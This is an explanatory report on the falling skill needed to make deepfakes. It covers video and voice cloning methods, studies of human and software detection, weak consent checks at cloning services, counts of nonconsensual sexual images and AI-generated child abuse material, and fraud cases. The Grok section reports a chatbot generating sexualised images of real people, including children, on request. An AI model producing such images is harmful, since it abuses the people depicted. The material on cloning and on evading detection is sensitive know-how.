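*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed production record. The researchers made 2,420 synthetic clips of people speaking in public, using seven recent video models that generate the whole scene instead of replacing a face in existing footage. The models worked from a written description or, in some cases, from the first frame of a real video. A separate AI model wrote the descriptions, so the results did not depend on anyone's skill at writing prompts. The three open-source models took between 3 and 33 minutes to generate a five-second clip on one data-centre processor. The researchers used the four commercial models through a paid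 website.

| Date | Attempt | Material | Time and equipment | Who made it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Poynter | Unstated | A consumer tool | Journalists | Failed |
| 2019 | Lee | 16 minutes of selected footage | Two weeks; $552 | A technology reporter | Unconvincing |
| 2021 | Tom Cruise videos | At least 18,000 pictures | Two months, then three or four days per clip; processors costing at least $11,590 | A visual effects artist and an impersonator | Convincing to most viewers, but not to forensic analysts |
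| 2023 | Mehta and colleagues, second part | Three hours of footage | Up to two hours; free cloud computing | Students with tutorials | Convincing only with the sound off |
| 2026 | Shykula and colleagues, open-source models | A description or one frame | 3 to 33 minutes per clip; one data-centre processor | Researchers with an automated process | Viewers missed more than half, with the sound off |

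The rows describe different tasks. Ume had to make a famous face match Fisher's performance for the length of a sketch, while Shykula and colleagues needed only a silent five-second clip of somebody talking. Even so, the effort required has fallen enormously, mostly because separate training for each face is no longer needed.

### Can viewers tell?

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of how well people spot fake faces in still pictures. In many of them, untrained viewers did little better than guessing when the fakes were good.

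A face the viewer already knows is a harder test. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose chatbot to make new pictures of 100 celebrities for *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. When 115 people judged a mixture of these and real photographs, they were right 52% of the time, no better than chance. Knowing the celebrity well did not help them spot the fakes. Another group saw two genuine photographs beside each picture and were right 58% of the time, so the title slightly overstates the result for viewers who have photographs to compare.

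Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces were better than ordinary viewers at spotting synthetic ones.

Video gives viewers only slightly more clues. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them synthetic, and the participants judged 62.5% correctly. In a smaller test with 87 people, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found an average accuracy of 60%. Viewers spotted 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those generated from text alone. Both teams selected their synthetic clips for realism, so a beginner's first attempt might be easier to spot.

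Shykula and colleagues come closer to showing what an unskilled user would get, because they ran the same automatic process for every clip. Their viewers, an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, caught 52.6% of the new fakes and wrongly flagged 24% of the real videos. On a balanced set of clips, they would be right about 64% of the time, close to the result in Xue's study. The researchers call the 52.6% detection rate "near chance" and subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", but viewers who were guessing would have flagged real and fake videos equally often.

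The subtitle does fit one of the models. Viewers caught only 27 of 107 clips (25%) that an open-source model had animated from a real first frame. They flagged genuine footage at about the same rate, so they could not tell the two apart. In Sarfraz and colleagues' test, viewers caught stills animated by an earlier model from the same developer 79% of the time. The two tests used different clips and different people, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

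The same study also tested older tools, using a collection of face-swaps and animated portraits. Viewers caught 74.5% of these fakes overall. They caught 627 of 758 animated portraits (83%) but only 231 of 394 face-swaps (59%), and in three of the eight sets of face-swaps they caught fewer than half. Face-swaps were therefore already difficult to spot before the latest video models arrived, probably because a face-swap keeps the real body, background and camera movement, and only the face has to be faked.

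Viewers scored higher in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), where 195 people judged 76% of videos correctly and caught 72% of the deepfakes. That study looked at how people combine what they see with what they hear, whereas Xue, Sarfraz, Shykula and their colleagues all removed the sound. This difference could explain the higher score, as could older or cruder fakes. In *SynthForensics* (2026), however, 118 people compared synthetic videos of people with real footage. Given the options "both" and "neither" as well, they identified the synthetic one about 40% of the time.

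Detection software does not reliably identify the new clips either. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on face manipulations from 2019 or earlier. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the best scored 69.7 on the new clips, and two scored below 50. Retraining the strongest detector on clips from one of the newer models raised its average from 76.0 to 82.3 on a subset of the videos. Retraining it on clips from either of two other models left the average almost unchanged or lowered it. This supports Hwang's argument that detectors improve once examples of a tool's output are available, but it also shows that examples from one tool may help little against another.

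### Which of the 2023 limits have gone

The main obstacles for Mehta's students were finding a suitable tool and debugging it. Someone using a finished product in 2026 has no code to debug. Lyu (2026), a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, writes in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that consumer tools have pushed the technical barrier "almost to zero". This is an expert's judgment and not a measurement, but the production records support it. Face-swapping also no longer requires hours of footage. One picture is enough to start from, although it cannot show how someone moves or what the other side of their face looks like, and people who know the target may notice the fake.

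The open-source models are less convenient. Anyone who uses them directly has to install them and find a powerful enough processor, so they still face part of the old debugging problem.

Commercial products have replaced some of the skill barrier with a permission barrier. The phone app in The Iowa Source's account required a live recording of its user. The chatbot in Kramer's study would not generate pictures of certain celebrities, so the researchers had to choose others. Shykula and colleagues did not use the commercial models to generate official statements, because the platform's terms restricted such content. These rules can stop a novice who would have had no technical difficulty, but their effect depends on each company's policy and how well the company enforces it.

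The tests had no sound, so they don't show whether the voice and lip timing, which gave away the 2023 fakes, have also been fixed. Lyu thinks fakes now reliably fool non-experts in low-resolution video calls and on social media, where poor picture quality hides mistakes.

Poor quality also hampers experts. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes forensic specialists who examine suspicious media for journalists and human rights workers. The specialists found clear signs of manipulation in a video of Burkina Faso's leader, but their software gave inconclusive results on a video of a Russian politician because the resolution was low. Some files they receive are recordings of a screen, and recording a file this way destroys much of the evidence. Nobody has yet measured how often such specialists err when judging novices' fakes mixed with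 genuine footage.

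## How much skill voice cloning has demanded since 2016

In 2023, novice students made fakes with tools that Mehta and colleagues had supplied. Their pictures passed a casual look, but the voices sounded only vaguely like Kevin, the person they were imitating. Two years later, listeners usually mistook voice clones from a service costing as little as $5 a month for the real person.

### How a cloned voice is made

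Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, describe a Google system that divides the work among three neural networks. A speaker encoder turns a recording into 256 numbers that describe the voice. A synthesiser takes those numbers and a text, and produces a spectrogram, which is a chart of how strong each band of frequencies is from moment to moment. A vocoder turns the chart into sound. With E, S and V for the three networks, the whole process is

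speech = V(S(text, E(recording)))

Training adjusts the encoder until it produces similar numbers for recordings of the same person and different numbers for recordings of different people, whatever they are saying. Google used 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people, which did not need to be transcribed. To clone a new voice, the user only has to run the trained encoder on a few seconds of speech.

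The alternative is to train the speech model further on each new voice. In February 2018, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported that further training gave slightly more natural and more accurate copies than an encoder, but took much more time and memory (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*).

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, which needs no separate speaker encoder. VALL-E converts each second of sound into 75 sets of eight codes, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800 codes. It takes these codes and the text to be spoken and predicts the codes that should come next, much as a chatbot continues a sentence. A decoder then turns the predicted codes into sound. Because the new speech continues the sample, it also keeps the speaker's emotion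 and the echo of the room.

According to Wang and colleagues, earlier systems were trained on dozens of hours of speech from one speaker or hundreds of hours from several. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of speech from more than 7,000 people. It can imitate a new voice from a three-second recording only because it was trained on so many others.

### From research systems to subscriptions

*Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes* (Farid, 2022) begins its account of modern voice synthesis with WaveNet in 2016. Engineers had avoided generating sound waves directly because each second contains 16,000 values or more. WaveNet generated them one value at a time. The results were highly realistic, and it could produce different speakers' voices. Google's 2018 system used a version of WaveNet as its vocoder.

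In 2019 a small team of researchers cloned the voice of the podcaster Joe Rogan. Farid could hardly tell the copy from the original, except for a slight difference in cadence, but knew of no formal test. As late as September 2022, he wrote that recreating a voice usually took several hours of recordings. A British firm used 30 minutes of recordings to recreate the voice of the actor Val Kilmer, who had lost his after throat surgery.

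Specialists still wanted hours of audio four years after Google had cloned voices from five seconds, probably because Google's copies sounded natural but not enough like the target.

The students in Mehta's study ran into the same limit. In the first part, where they could choose any tool, most of those who made a fake voice used a free, open-source program based on Google's design. In the second part everyone used it, and 26 of 29 produced a voice. Students spent about a quarter of their time in the first part on sound and more than half on video. But the five reviewers judged none of the first set of voices similar to Kevin's. They rated about 65% as human but not like him, and 35% as vaguely like him. Having three hours of Kevin's speech probably helped little, because the program condenses any recording into one short list of numbers.

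Commercial services then removed the need to run any code. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with an instant cloning service, using just two recordings of each person. A magician had used the same service to make the fake Joe Biden call of January 2024 for $150.

*Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes Voice Engine, a comparable tool from OpenAI. The company first developed it in late 2022, and it needs a single 15-second sample to clone a voice. OpenAI let a small group of partners test it, but decided in March 2024 not to release it widely because of the potential for misuse, especially in an election year. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell audiences that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual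 users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the output and urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers.

This decision kept one product away from novices, but they could still clone voices with the $5 service already on the market. Researchers also kept improving the technique. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes the successor to Microsoft's model as the first system to reach "human parity" when copying an unfamiliar voice from a short sample.

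By July 2026, a customer could clone a voice from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds with a service that required only an e-mail address to open an account. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) gives the price as $19 a month, billed annually.

| Date | Tool | Recording of the target | Cost | User | Likeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Google's system | About 5 seconds | Research only | Researchers | Partial |
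| 2019 | Joe Rogan clone | Unstated | Unstated | A small research team | Very close, in Farid's opinion |
| By 2022 | Val Kilmer clone | 30 minutes | Unstated | A specialist firm | Recognisable to people around him |
| 2023 | Open-source program | Three hours available | Free | Students with a tutorial | Vague |
| 2023 | VALL-E | 3 seconds | Research only | Researchers | Much closer than the best earlier quick method |
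| 2024 | Voice Engine | 15 seconds | Limited preview | Approved partners | Close, according to OpenAI |
| 2025 | Instant cloning service | Two recordings | From $5 a month | Anyone with an account | Usually accepted as the same person |
| 2026 | Service in the Consumer Federation's complaint | 5 to 60 seconds | From $19 a month | Anyone with an e-mail address | Not measured |

### What the companies checked

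Voice cloning took so little skill that the main obstacle to copying someone else's voice was whatever proof of consent the company required. In March 2025 the non-profit product tester Consumer Reports tried six services on existing recordings of one of its employees. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), these four only required users to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming that they had a legal right to the voice. The other two required more, but their checks were also unreliable.

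Price was not much of an obstacle. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reports that few of the six charged for making a clone, and one that did charged $5. That company said it screened customers, attached signed data to its audio to show where it came from, and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. Blocking those voices does not protect private people, whose voices a criminal would need to deceive their relatives or colleagues.

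The test used one employee's voice, so it shows that these services would clone a person without good evidence of consent, but it doesn't measure how often customers abused them. At least one company may have changed little since. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, asked US regulators to investigate a service it accused of relying on little more than a ticked box.

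### Does it sound human, and does it sound like this person?

A cloned voice can sound human without sounding much like the person it copies. In Google's tests, listeners rated naturalness and similarity to the target speaker from 1 to 5. On two sets of voices, copies of unfamiliar speakers scored 4.20 and 4.12 for naturalness, about 0.3 below real speech. They scored 3.28 and 3.03 for similarity, while real recordings of the same person scored 4.67 and 4.33.

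Barrington and colleagues tested the two qualities on separate groups. In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of recordings and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. When a pair contained a real voice and its clone, the typical (median) listener said "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two people chosen because they sounded alike.

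The other 300 listeners knew that some voices were artificial and had to pick them out one at a time. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. This is better than guessing, but worse than the 70% to 80% accuracy that earlier studies found with less advanced clones. Listeners did better with longer clips and with spontaneous speech.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners were even less able to tell clones from people. In one experiment, 50 listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In another, 50 new listeners judged 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices to be human. Listeners could still recognise artificial voices generated without copying anyone, and called only about 40% of those human.

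The test conditions favoured the clones. Lavan and colleagues cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech, regenerated any clip with an obvious fault, and used single sentences read aloud, which Barrington's results suggest are hard to judge. They also removed breaths and other noises from the real recordings, which may have made the people sound less human. But screening a few clips for faults takes more patience than training, and someone planning a deception would have good reason to do it.

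The largest test of identity is the more recent *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), in which 1,290 listeners made almost 125,000 judgments about the voices of 100 public figures. They judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two separate real recordings of one person and 26% for recordings of two different people. The rate for clones is much lower than Barrington's 83%, but only 10 percentage points below the rate for real recordings of one person.

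A fairer comparison measures how far a clone has moved from sounding like somebody else to sounding like the target:

closeness = (clone − other person) / (same person − other person)

Each term is the listeners' score for that kind of pair. The result is 0 if the clone sounds no more like the target than another person does, and 1 if it sounds as much like the target as a second real recording does.

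| Test | Clone | Same person | Other person | Closeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues, first set of voices (2018) | 3.28 | 4.67 | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Jia and colleagues, second set (2018) | 3.03 | 4.33 | 1.83 | 0.48 |
| Barrington and colleagues (2025) | 83.3% | 100% | 11.1% | 0.81 |
| Tang and Groh (2026) | 59% | 69% | 26% | 0.77 |

The two recent studies agree closely on this measure, although their raw scores differ. The comparison with 2018 is rougher because Google's listeners gave ratings, while listeners in the recent studies answered yes or no. If anything, the comparison understates the progress, because the recent studies compared people who were more alike, which makes high closeness harder to reach. Google compared each target with other speakers of the same gender.

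Mehta's five reviewers faced a stricter test than Barrington's listeners, because they knew the recordings might be fake and could answer "vaguely like" instead of choosing between yes and no. This difference in method explains some of the gap between 2023, when no voices were judged similar, and 2025, when about 80% were accepted. Most of the gap is probably real, because the students were using a 2018 design, and Google's own listeners had also found its copies only partly convincing.

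Lyu wrote in January 2026 that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". Lavan's results support this claim as far as whether a short, cleaned-up clip sounds human, but it is too strong if it also means that a clone sounds like the person it copies. For 26% of the clones in Tang and Groh's study, most listeners heard a different person from the target, and for another 16% they were evenly split. Someone who makes a single clone may therefore get one that doesn't sound like the target.

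These experiments also did not test whether people can detect a clone of a relative's voice, which matters most in a family emergency scam. Barrington's listeners did not know the speakers, and in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials the listener could not name the public figure. People match familiar voices more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a parent might notice a difference that a stranger would miss. But a parent who gets a scam call may still miss it, because they are frightened and are not comparing two clips.

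### Why voices fooled people before live video did

Fake audio contains much less data than fake video. VALL-E's output has 24,000 values per second, while even a modest video of 1280 by 720 pixels at 25 frames per second has about 23 million pixels per second, almost a thousand times as many. The makers of the best early fakes also needed far less source material for a voice than for a video. Half an hour of recordings was enough to clone Kilmer's voice, while the Tom Cruise videos required at least 18,000 pictures and an impersonator.

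A voice alone also gives the audience less to check. A video of someone talking needs a convincing voice too, and the lips have to move in time with it. Poor lip-syncing was one of the faults that exposed the students' videos. Barrington and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised fake political speeches less reliably from sound alone than from video with sound.

The telephone also helps the faker. An ordinary line carries only a narrow range of frequencies, which removes some of the detail that might expose a clone, and callers are used to poor sound. Barrington, Lavan and Tang all played their clips over the internet, so they may have underestimated how well clones work on the phone. But a real call can also be harder for the faker than a test clip, because it may last longer and the other person can ask questions.

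Live video has to meet all these demands at once and react immediately. Tools that transferred one person's expressions to another's face in real time had existed for years, and Farid listed free versions in 2022. But generating the whole head was harder than altering a mouth or swapping a face. At the start of 2026, Lyu still described fully synthetic video-call participants as a future development, though perhaps only months away.

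## Counting the misuse: sexual images made without consent

Sexual images made without consent are the best-documented misuse of synthetic media by unskilled people. The image can be a still picture, and nobody has to believe it is real, so the tools were good enough for this purpose years before they could imitate a colleague on a video call.

### From counting videos to counting tools

In its 2019 report, *The State of Deepfakes*, Deeptrace classified 96% of the 14,678 deepfake videos it had found as pornographic. The top four sites dedicated to pornographic deepfakes had drawn more than 134 million views, although the oldest of these sites dated only from February 2018. Every pornographic deepfake in the count showed a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Women were the subjects of 39% of the non-pornographic deepfakes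 that Deeptrace examined on YouTube.

These figures show what people mostly used deepfakes for in 2019, but not who made them. A believable face-swap still took days of work, so a small group of practised hobbyists could have produced most of the videos.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined deepfake tools, specifically image models that people had adapted to depict one particular person and posted for anyone to download. On one site, the study found 34,439 models labelled as depicting a celebrity, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people labelled as celebrities were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample of 2,083 deepfake models checked by hand, 96% depicted women.

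Only 2,804 users had posted the 34,439 models, with an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader. These users adapted the models, and everyone else only had to find one and run it. Many of the uploaders were not committed specialists. Half posted just one model, though one user posted 975. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that even adapting a model now takes little time, computing power or expertise.

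Nobody can calculate the number of sexual images from the downloads, because one downloaded model can produce thousands of pictures or none. The site banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a model was for. About 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude", but people could have used a much higher share than either for sexual images.

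### What children report

UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) gives the largest estimate of victims. It states that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries "disclosed" that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Researchers reached this number by surveying about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaling the answers up to the whole population.

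In some of the countries the rate was 1 in 25, or about 40 children in a sample of 1,000. For a simple random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 5.4%, and it would probably be somewhat wider for a household survey. The answers can also be wrong in both directions, because children cannot report pictures they have never seen and may misjudge how the ones they have seen were made. Still, a few experts working by hand could not have produced abuse on this scale.

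Surveys in which people report what happened to others give higher figures. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. A whole school can hear about a single case, so this figure is not the share of students who were victims.

A British helpline lets children report sexual images of themselves. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports in 2025 included at least one image that the child believed was fake, and 420 did in the first half of 2026. Children have only been able to mark an image as faked since 2025, so part of the increase may come from more of them using the option. "Faked" also covers ordinary photo editing.

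### The Internet Watch Foundation's 260-fold rise

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which runs that helpline with the charity Childline, also searches the internet for child sexual abuse material and has it removed. Its analysts found 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The rise is usually reported as "more than 260-fold".

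The 260-fold ratio is large mainly because the 2024 count was only 13. If the analysts had found one more collection of 30 videos that year, the rise to 3,443 would have been 80-fold. The half-yearly figures are more informative. The Japan Times (2025) reported two videos for the first half of 2024 and 1,286 for the first half of 2025, which leaves 11 and 2,157 for the second halves. Almost all of the 260-fold rise therefore happened around the start of 2025. From the first half of 2025 to the second, when the base was no longer tiny, the count grew about 1.7-fold.

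The IWF's other counts for the same two years look very different. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the total for 2025 and puts the increase on the year before at 14%. That implies a total of about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all still images.

| AI-generated abuse material found by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
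| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | Down by about a third |
| Videos and stills together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | 2.5 times as many |

The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that, according to analysts, some makers seemed to have moved from stills to video. Several open-source video models came out in 2025, which would explain the timing. The same page warns that the totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. The fall in stills did not last, as the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

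So the 260-fold rise is good evidence that realistic AI-generated abuse videos went from almost unknown to common within about a year. It does not measure how many exist, how many people make them, or how much abuse material AI has added overall. AI-generated videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos the IWF assessed in 2025, and the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts the share for stills at 1%.

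The IWF's evidence on skill is mixed. Its analysts describe websites that make simple abuse videos for any visitor, with no effort, but also makers who use powerful hardware and processes that take months to master. One offender predicted that within a year or two people would make whole films this way, with "no skills with editing or tech", so he or she evidently thought films still took some skill. The IWF does not record which kind of maker produced each of its 3,443 videos, so the total cannot be used to count misuse by novices.

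### Who makes the images

The most direct evidence about the makers comes from South Korea. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) describes a wave of sexual deepfakes, exposed in August 2024, that involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims. More than 80% of the suspects authorities identified were minors, and the images spread mainly through encrypted group chats.

Suspects are not a random sample of the people who make these images. A pupil who fakes a classmate is probably easier to trace than an anonymous adult, and some suspects may only have passed images on. But only a large bias would change the conclusion. If the police were four times as likely to identify a minor as an adult, 80 identified minors and 20 identified adults would still mean that half of the offenders were minors. Some teenagers can program, but it is very unlikely that so many in so many schools had learned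 the skills face-swapping required in 2018.

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, shows how little a user may now have to do. In December 2025 its developer, xAI, began letting users edit images with it. A single public request on X could then both make a sexual fake and publish it, which had previously been separate steps. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that within weeks Grok had generated millions of sexualised images of real people, including children. The European Commission opened an investigation.

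Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often this still happened afterwards. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and examined 50,041 in which it had produced an image. Software flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations examined. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and so may have consented. The study's definition includes sexualised pictures without nudity, so it is broader than Deeptrace's category of pornography.

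The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. Most of the 839 appear only once, while the nine most active account for a fifth of the cases. Because this is a sample, a user who appears once may have made many more such requests. Still, the pattern is similar to that of the uploaders in the Oxford study, with a few very active people and many occasional ones.

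About 81% of the people depicted looked female. Software classed 23% as private individuals, but Fontana and colleagues checked its labels for people's public roles and found only 52% were correct, so the 23% figure is very unreliable.

Private people are clearly common targets elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on an anonymous message board used for sexual requests. In 86% of the threads, the poster asked for a synthetic sexual image of a real person. The posters often described the victim as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. Although easy tools were available in 2025, many people still asked a stranger to make the image rather than making it themselves.

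None of these sources recorded whether the makers had training, so the claim that untrained people make most synthetic intimate images is an inference. The inference is strong for schools, where most suspects were children, and for Grok, where users only had to write a sentence. It is weaker for the forums and the IWF's material.

### Why a crude fake does harm

Anyone reading one of the Grok threads could see the request next to the image, and so knew the image was fake. It was still a sexual picture of a recognisable person, shown publicly without that person's consent.

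Faked sexual images can harm people in several ways even when nobody believes they are real. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe victims who are humiliated among people they know, and harassed and stalked by strangers, because the images often circulate with a name or other identifying details. Extortion can also work, since the victim only has to fear what others will think. The charity that runs Childline says children who contact the service about faked images are often frightened and ashamed.

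The research on long-term effects mostly concerns sexual images in general. According to Fontana and colleagues, McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people about this kind of abuse and found isolation and broken relationships that outlasted the initial distress. We can't tell from such interviews whether a known fake hurts less than a genuine photograph. Realism probably makes some harms worse, for example when an employer believes the picture, but an image made with a beginner's tool can harm someone without being that convincing.

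This also limits what detection can do. Hwang expected detectors to contain common fakes, and platforms can use them to find images to delete. But the victim's classmates may already know that a picture is fake, so proving it may not tell them anything new. Researchers have also worked mostly on other problems. Of 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake, Raza found 276 about videos of public figures and one about intimate images made by the victim's peers.

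### Attempts to take access back

Governments and companies have tried several times to reverse what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "access ratchet".

In early 2018 Reddit banned the forum where face-swapping had first spread. A week later a new site opened that became the best-known host of deepfake pornography. The withdrawal of FakeApp, the early face-swapping program, had no lasting effect either, because free open-source software did the same job. Deeptrace's count was still growing fast in mid-2019.

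The successor site closed on 5 May 2025, after seven years. Its operators said that a "critical service provider" had cut it off. One week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, real or synthetic, without their consent. Nobody has confirmed that the Act caused the closure.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the two events to test whether such measures reduce the abuse. They followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025 and compared the sections devoted to synthetic images with sections for other kinds of pornography. The comparison used a "synthetic control", which is a weighted average of the other sections:

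gap = posts observed − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights add up to 1, and the researchers chose them so that the average before the House vote matched the section of interest as closely as possible. Any later gap between the two lines estimates the effect of the events.

The gap was positive on all three forums. On the first, the fakes section received an average of 737 more posts a week than its control, and 111 more new or returning contributors. On the second, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, but two related sections showed no clear change. The message board for requests gained about 3,300 posts. To test whether chance could explain these results, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it had been the target. The fakes section on the first forum diverged more than any of the other 26. The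 message board had only nine usable comparison sections, so even ranking first there would happen by chance one time in ten.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the Act's passage "caused" some of these increases, but their method cannot establish this. Image and video models improved quickly during 2025, and better models would raise activity in sections for synthetic images but not in the others. On the first forum the rise began in March, before either event, and the message board had been offline for much of April. The Act may even have slowed the rise. The data do rule out a sustained fall on these forums.

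The closure also had less effect than the site's reputation suggests. An earlier study had counted 1,880 people who posted images or videos there, while the fakes section of the first forum alone had 12,151, so anyone who wanted to move already had a large alternative.

But forum members are committed users, and a ban may affect casual ones more. Somebody who would type one request into an app they already have open may not go looking for an obscure website. X moved Grok's image generation behind a paid tier, which could have tested this. Fontana and colleagues still found sexualised images on every day they sampled after the scandal. But the earlier estimate of "millions" is a total and theirs is a share of public conversations, so comparing them can't show how far the abuse had fallen.

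A ban can work on a company's own site if the company controls access and enforces its rules. The site that hosted 34,439 celebrity models prohibited realistic models of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no realistic models of children there. The IWF's analysts see people sharing models of known child victims, so such models exist elsewhere.

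The Take It Down Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images promptly when someone reports them. That duty began only in May 2026, after the forum study had ended. An earlier experiment suggests that it could get images taken down sooner. Qiwei and colleagues (2024), whose audit Fontana and colleagues describe, reported test images to X. In three weeks, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual sexual content, but copyright complaints about such images led to fast removals. American copyright law already gave platforms a strong reason to respond to those complaints. Faster removal would reduce the harm done by each image, but it wouldn't make new ones harder to create.

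Newer laws target the tools. Britain has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce child sexual abuse images or to distribute such a model. Developing one carries a prison sentence of up to five years. The government has also moved to ban "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person appear naked. The IWF's count of still images fell in 2025 but rose sharply in the first half of 2026. Because the IWF searches for material worldwide, that rise can't show how the law has affected makers in Britain.

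## Counting the misuse: fraud and impersonation

Unlike a fake sexual image, a fake used for fraud has to convince someone to hand over money. Police and consumer agencies count the money lost reasonably well, but they rarely know how the fraudster made the fake. In the United States, complaints that mention AI accounted for about 4% of reported internet crime losses in 2025, though the true share could be higher or lower.

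### Three famous cases

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 ($243,000) to Hungary, believing that the chief executive of its German parent company had asked for it by phone. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) took its account from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. The Daily Herald's *An AI first* reports that the insurer declined to name the company and that the victim later called the request "rather strange" in an email.

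The evidence for cloning is that the victim recognised his boss's slight German accent and the "melody" of his voice, and that the insurer thought the caller had probably used commercial software. Such software existed, and Bateman notes that one seller claimed to need only five minutes of recorded speech. But a skilled human mimic can also copy an accent, and Bateman writes only that the criminals "apparently" used cloning.

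The claim that criminals cloned a company director's voice in the $35 million theft of 2020 comes from investigators in the United Arab Emirates, who made it when asking the American authorities to gather evidence. A Forbes journalist found the request in US court records. Accounts based on it disagree about the victim. *Deep Voice Facilitated $35 Million Bank Heist in 2020* (2021) places the theft at a bank in the Emirates, while a version of the Forbes article describes a branch manager of a Japanese company in Hong Kong. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* says the company's banker took the call and that emailed instructions backed it up. All these accounts rely on the same request, so together they are no stronger evidence than one of them.

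In the best-known case, an employee of the British engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred HK$200 million (about US$25 million) in January 2024 after a video conference with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arup confirmed that it had reported "an incident of fraud" to the police, according to Dezeen.

A senior police officer told reporters that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024), though people often retell the case as a live conversation with synthetic colleagues. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the police "believed" that the fraudsters had made the conference from public clips of the company officer they were impersonating. A recording is much easier to fake than a live call because its makers can discard bad attempts.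 The fraudsters also used written messages, so the video may not have caused the loss on its own.

### Hong Kong's count

Hong Kong's police have kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023. They recorded three cases up to the end of May 2024, including the Arup case. They recorded one more in October, which the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21* describes.

| Date | Victims | Amount | Who says AI was used | Main uncertainty |
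| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
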